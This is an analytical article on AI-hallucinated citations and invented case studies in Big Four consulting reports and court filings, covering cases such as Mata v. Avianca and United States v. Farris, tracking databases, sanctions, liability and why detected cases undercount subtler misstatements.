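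In June 2026, GPTZero published its findings on a KPMG report about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of several steps on their own. The report had been public since October 2025. Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI* gives the results for its 45 citations:

| Result | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accurately identifies a real source | 5 | 11% |
| Real source, but with a reworded title or invented details | 28 | 62% |
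| Too vague or faulty to trace | 12 | 27% |

Most of the faulty references led back to something real, so "only five accurate citations" doesn't mean that KPMG cited 40 non-existent works. The case studies were a more serious problem. The report made false claims about how the Swiss bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, the Swiss railways and Transport for London used AI, and all four disputed them, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*. A call to any of them would have exposed the problem. KPMG removed the report and began investigating how it came to be published, according to ThreatCluster's *KPMG Withdraws AI Report Amid Hallucination Claims*.

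In July 2026, GPTZero criticised reports from PwC's Middle East firm. One report cited a PwC survey in which 70 percent of chief executives in the region expected generative AI to reshape their business. The footnote led to a real news article that never mentioned the survey, according to *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026). The figure may well be correct, but a reader can't confirm it from the article. Another report promoted a PwC product, Citizen Pulse, by claiming that the governments of four named countries relied on it. The Decoder's *PwC has allegedly published AI-generated reports containing false or fabricated sources* found no evidence for this. PwC Middle East replied that it takes accuracy seriously and was "updating a limited number of supporting citations".

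Accenture is the latest firm to face such an allegation. On 7 November, Cawley (2026) reported in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* an accusation that one of the firm's papers contained as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies. This accusation is weaker evidence than a withdrawn report or a disclosure by the firm.

Even a withdrawal doesn't show that a language model caused the errors. Deloitte acknowledged using AI in both of its cases. For KPMG, the system and the extent of its use "remain unconfirmed", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026). One link in a PwC report had a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT. This is good evidence that somebody used the chatbot to find a source, but not that the chatbot wrote the text.

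GPTZero profits from publicity about false citations, so its findings need independent confirmation. The Financial Times verified its findings about KPMG and PwC, and anyone can check whether a footnote leads to the right source. It is much harder to check GPTZero's estimate that one PwC report was 84 percent likely to be entirely AI-generated, or its statement, reported by Fortune (2026), that its citation tool is more than 99 percent accurate. We can't tell from the accuracy figure alone how many correct references the tool flags by mistake.

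The same tool found false references in papers that had passed peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Its reviewers presumably know more about language models than almost anyone, but that expertise doesn't help much if they don't look up the references.

### How many cases courts have found

Court filings provide many more examples, because an opponent has a reason to look for mistakes and judges publish their decisions. The best-known is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also generated. They had checked the model's output against more of its output instead of an independent record.

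*Mata* is an early entry in a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French legal scholar. The database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. It had 486 cases in late October 2025 (Cronkite News, 2025), 1,455 on 17 May 2026 (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

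The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the unfinished fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

Delays in finding cases probably explain part of the decline. Robert's figures imply that 1,406 of the 2,334 cases date from before April 2026. Adding about half of the 435 cases from the second quarter gives roughly 1,630 by 17 May, but the database had only 1,455 that day. About 175 cases from that period must have been added later, and the counts for recent quarters may grow in the same way. Courts also take time to rule, so a fall in decisions reflects filings from months earlier.

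Charlotin sorts the errors into types such as fabricated cases, false quotations and misrepresented cases. A single filing often has several types. The entry for *Mata*, for example, lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. The balance may be shifting away from fabricated cases. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements about real cases, and that these errors are harder to recognise than fake cases. The brief in that case contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations.

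### United States v. Farris

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows that such errors can remain even after hours of work by an experienced lawyer. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug offences and was appealing against a longer sentence he received for leading others. His court-appointed lawyer had practised for 40 years without disciplinary action.

A member of the lawyer's staff uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the maker of the legal database Westlaw, and the tool produced a first draft. The lawyer spent six hours adding to the draft, and he used the same process for a second brief. He admitted that he had not adequately checked the citations.

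Every authority the judges questioned was real, but the briefs contained three quotations that did not appear in the cited works. The briefs also misrepresented two earlier decisions. According to the main brief, the court in *United States v. Washington* had reversed a longer sentence of this kind, but the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court had ruled for the defendant on a technical question about how to count the people involved. The brief attributed the ruling to a lack of evidence that he had supervised anyone, although he had conceded supervising someone.

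A defence lawyer would hope to find these arguments, which made them plausible to the person who most needed to check them. The judges became suspicious partly because the file still had the name "CoCounsel Skill Results" on it. They then looked up the quotations and couldn't find the wording, or anything close to it, in any relevant authority.

The court refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. It ordered new briefs from a new lawyer, so Farris had to wait longer for a decision on his sentence, though he had not made the errors.

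### Checks that a false claim can pass

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute, the defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI and filed a corrected version. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

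The legal scholars Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park call a citation "referentially valid" if it leads to a real authority and "propositionally valid" if it describes that authority defensibly, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). Searching the authority for any quoted words is a useful step between checking that it exists and checking that the citation describes it defensibly.

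| Claim | Does the source exist? | Are the quoted words in it? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawford's book in Deloitte's Australian report | No | – | No |
| The quotation from *Washington* in the Farris brief | Yes | No | No |
| The corrected descriptions in *Leiske* | Yes | Nothing quoted | No |
| PwC's 70 percent, with a link to a news article | Yes | Nothing quoted | No |

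Software can answer the question in the second column. The Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, has a free tool that compares legal citations with more than 18 million in its collection. But as Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, the tool doesn't check whether a case supports the point it is cited for, which requires reading the case carefully. A firm that relied only on such a tool would catch the first error in the table and miss the other three.

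### Who gets caught

Most people in Charlotin's database represent themselves, though Hicks counts more than 800 cases that involve licensed lawyers. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford analysis by Pfefferkorn, covers 114 such cases from American courts between June 2023 and October 2025. They involved 129 law firms and public offices. Half were lawyers working alone, 40 percent were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two had more than 1,000 lawyers.

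The court records named the AI tool in just 34 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of these, and Westlaw's tools, which are made for lawyers, appeared in six.

These shares don't show that small firms make more errors, because Pfefferkorn doesn't compare them with the number of court filings that firms of each size make. Large firms may use AI just as much but have more staff to catch the errors before filing. The British lawyer Lee (2026) gives a similar warning in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* about a collection in which 64 percent of the entries are categorized under people without a lawyer and 18 percent under lawyers. Those percentages don't show which group makes errors more often.

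### Where responsibility has fallen

In court, the lawyer who signs a document answers for it. The judges in *Farris* held that lawyers have the same duty to verify citations whatever tool they use, even one from a trusted legal supplier. They also held that leaving the check to office staff did not satisfy this duty. The Fifth Circuit, which decided *Fletcher*, had considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify that a person had checked any AI-generated text, but decided that existing rules were enough.

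The penalties vary widely. The lawyer in *Fletcher* had to pay 2,500 dollars and those in *Mata* 5,000 dollars, both partly because they had misled the court after someone discovered the errors. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit imposed sanctions of more than 100,000 dollars on two lawyers, according to Reddick's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six Figure Sanctions*. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that one of their briefs cited a Supreme Court case on false speech for the opposite of what it says. An Australian lawyer apologised but still lost the right to practise as a principal, the status needed to run a firm (Social Science Space, *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents*, 2026).

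Small fines are a weak deterrent if few errors come to light. Suppose that checking a brief properly takes time worth 900 dollars. A lawyer who cares only about money would find the check worthwhile only if skipping it carried at least an 18 percent chance of a 5,000 dollar fine (900 ÷ 5,000). If the fine were 100,000 dollars, a 0.9 percent chance would be enough. Most lawyers also care about their clients and their reputation, so they would find the check worthwhile even if the chance of a fine were lower than this.

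Courts tend to be more lenient with people who have no lawyer. According to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026), New York judges dealt with false citations in at least 13 cases in a year, six of them involving people who represented themselves, and did not impose large fines on non-lawyers. But Charlotin's database includes a Maine case in which the court dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint and ordered payment of the other side's costs.

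A company can also be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of a man who had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after the journey. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

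The tribunal also saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Lawyers, by contrast, must check everything they file. The difference makes sense because the airline controlled both the chatbot and the policy, whereas a court relies on the lawyer to have read the cases. The decision doesn't bind other courts. The airline also provided no information about the technology, so the chatbot may not have been a language model.

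Consulting clients have less protection unless their contract provides it. The Australian government got part of its money back, but KPMG and PwC published their reports for free to attract clients, so there was no fee to refund. To recover damages, readers who relied on the figures would have to show that the firm owed them a duty of care and that the error caused a loss.

Insurance may not cover that loss either. Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Claims about bad professional advice usually fall under professional liability insurance, but the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader "absolute" AI exclusion for those policies. A firm whose policy contains such a clause might itself have to pay for losses caused by an invented reference.

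### Why caught cases are a poor sample

Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." That may be right, but a count of 2,334 cases can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI or how many errors went unnoticed.

Known errors also overrepresent the kinds that are easy to find. Suppose 100 filings contain an invented case and 900 misstate a real one. If courts catch 50 percent of the inventions but only 2 percent of the misstatements, they will find 50 filings with inventions and 18 with misstatements. Inventions will make up 74 percent of the faulty filings caught but only 10 percent of all faulty filings. These figures are hypothetical, but tests by Fan and colleagues also suggest that misstatements are more common than inventions, since most of GPT-5.2's hallucinated claims on research questions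 cited real papers.

GPTZero's investigations have the same bias because, as *Chasing the Hallucinations* explains, they start with an automated search for reports with hallucinated citations. That search would miss a report with perfect footnotes and an unjustified forecast.

Checking a large sample doesn't depend on someone getting caught, but it has given different results in law and science. Sobel, Liu and Park examined millions of American court filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no sudden rise in invalid citations. About 6 percent of citations were defective every year, including the years before ChatGPT. If AI had invented the cases in another 0.2 percent of citations, the total would have risen only from 6.0 to 6.2 percent, and ordinary human errors could easily hide a change that small.

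Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in scientific papers and found a sharp rise in hallucinated references, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint sites had caught only a fraction of them. But the audit counted only references to works that don't exist.

The known cases also involve documents that someone outside the firm could read and had a reason to examine. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), for example, the opposing party spotted a government lawyer's fabricated quotations and misstated cases. An internal market analysis or budget has no opposing party. If a manager enters an invented exit fee of 16,000 euros in one, no judge or journalist will look for the contract clause that supposedly sets it.
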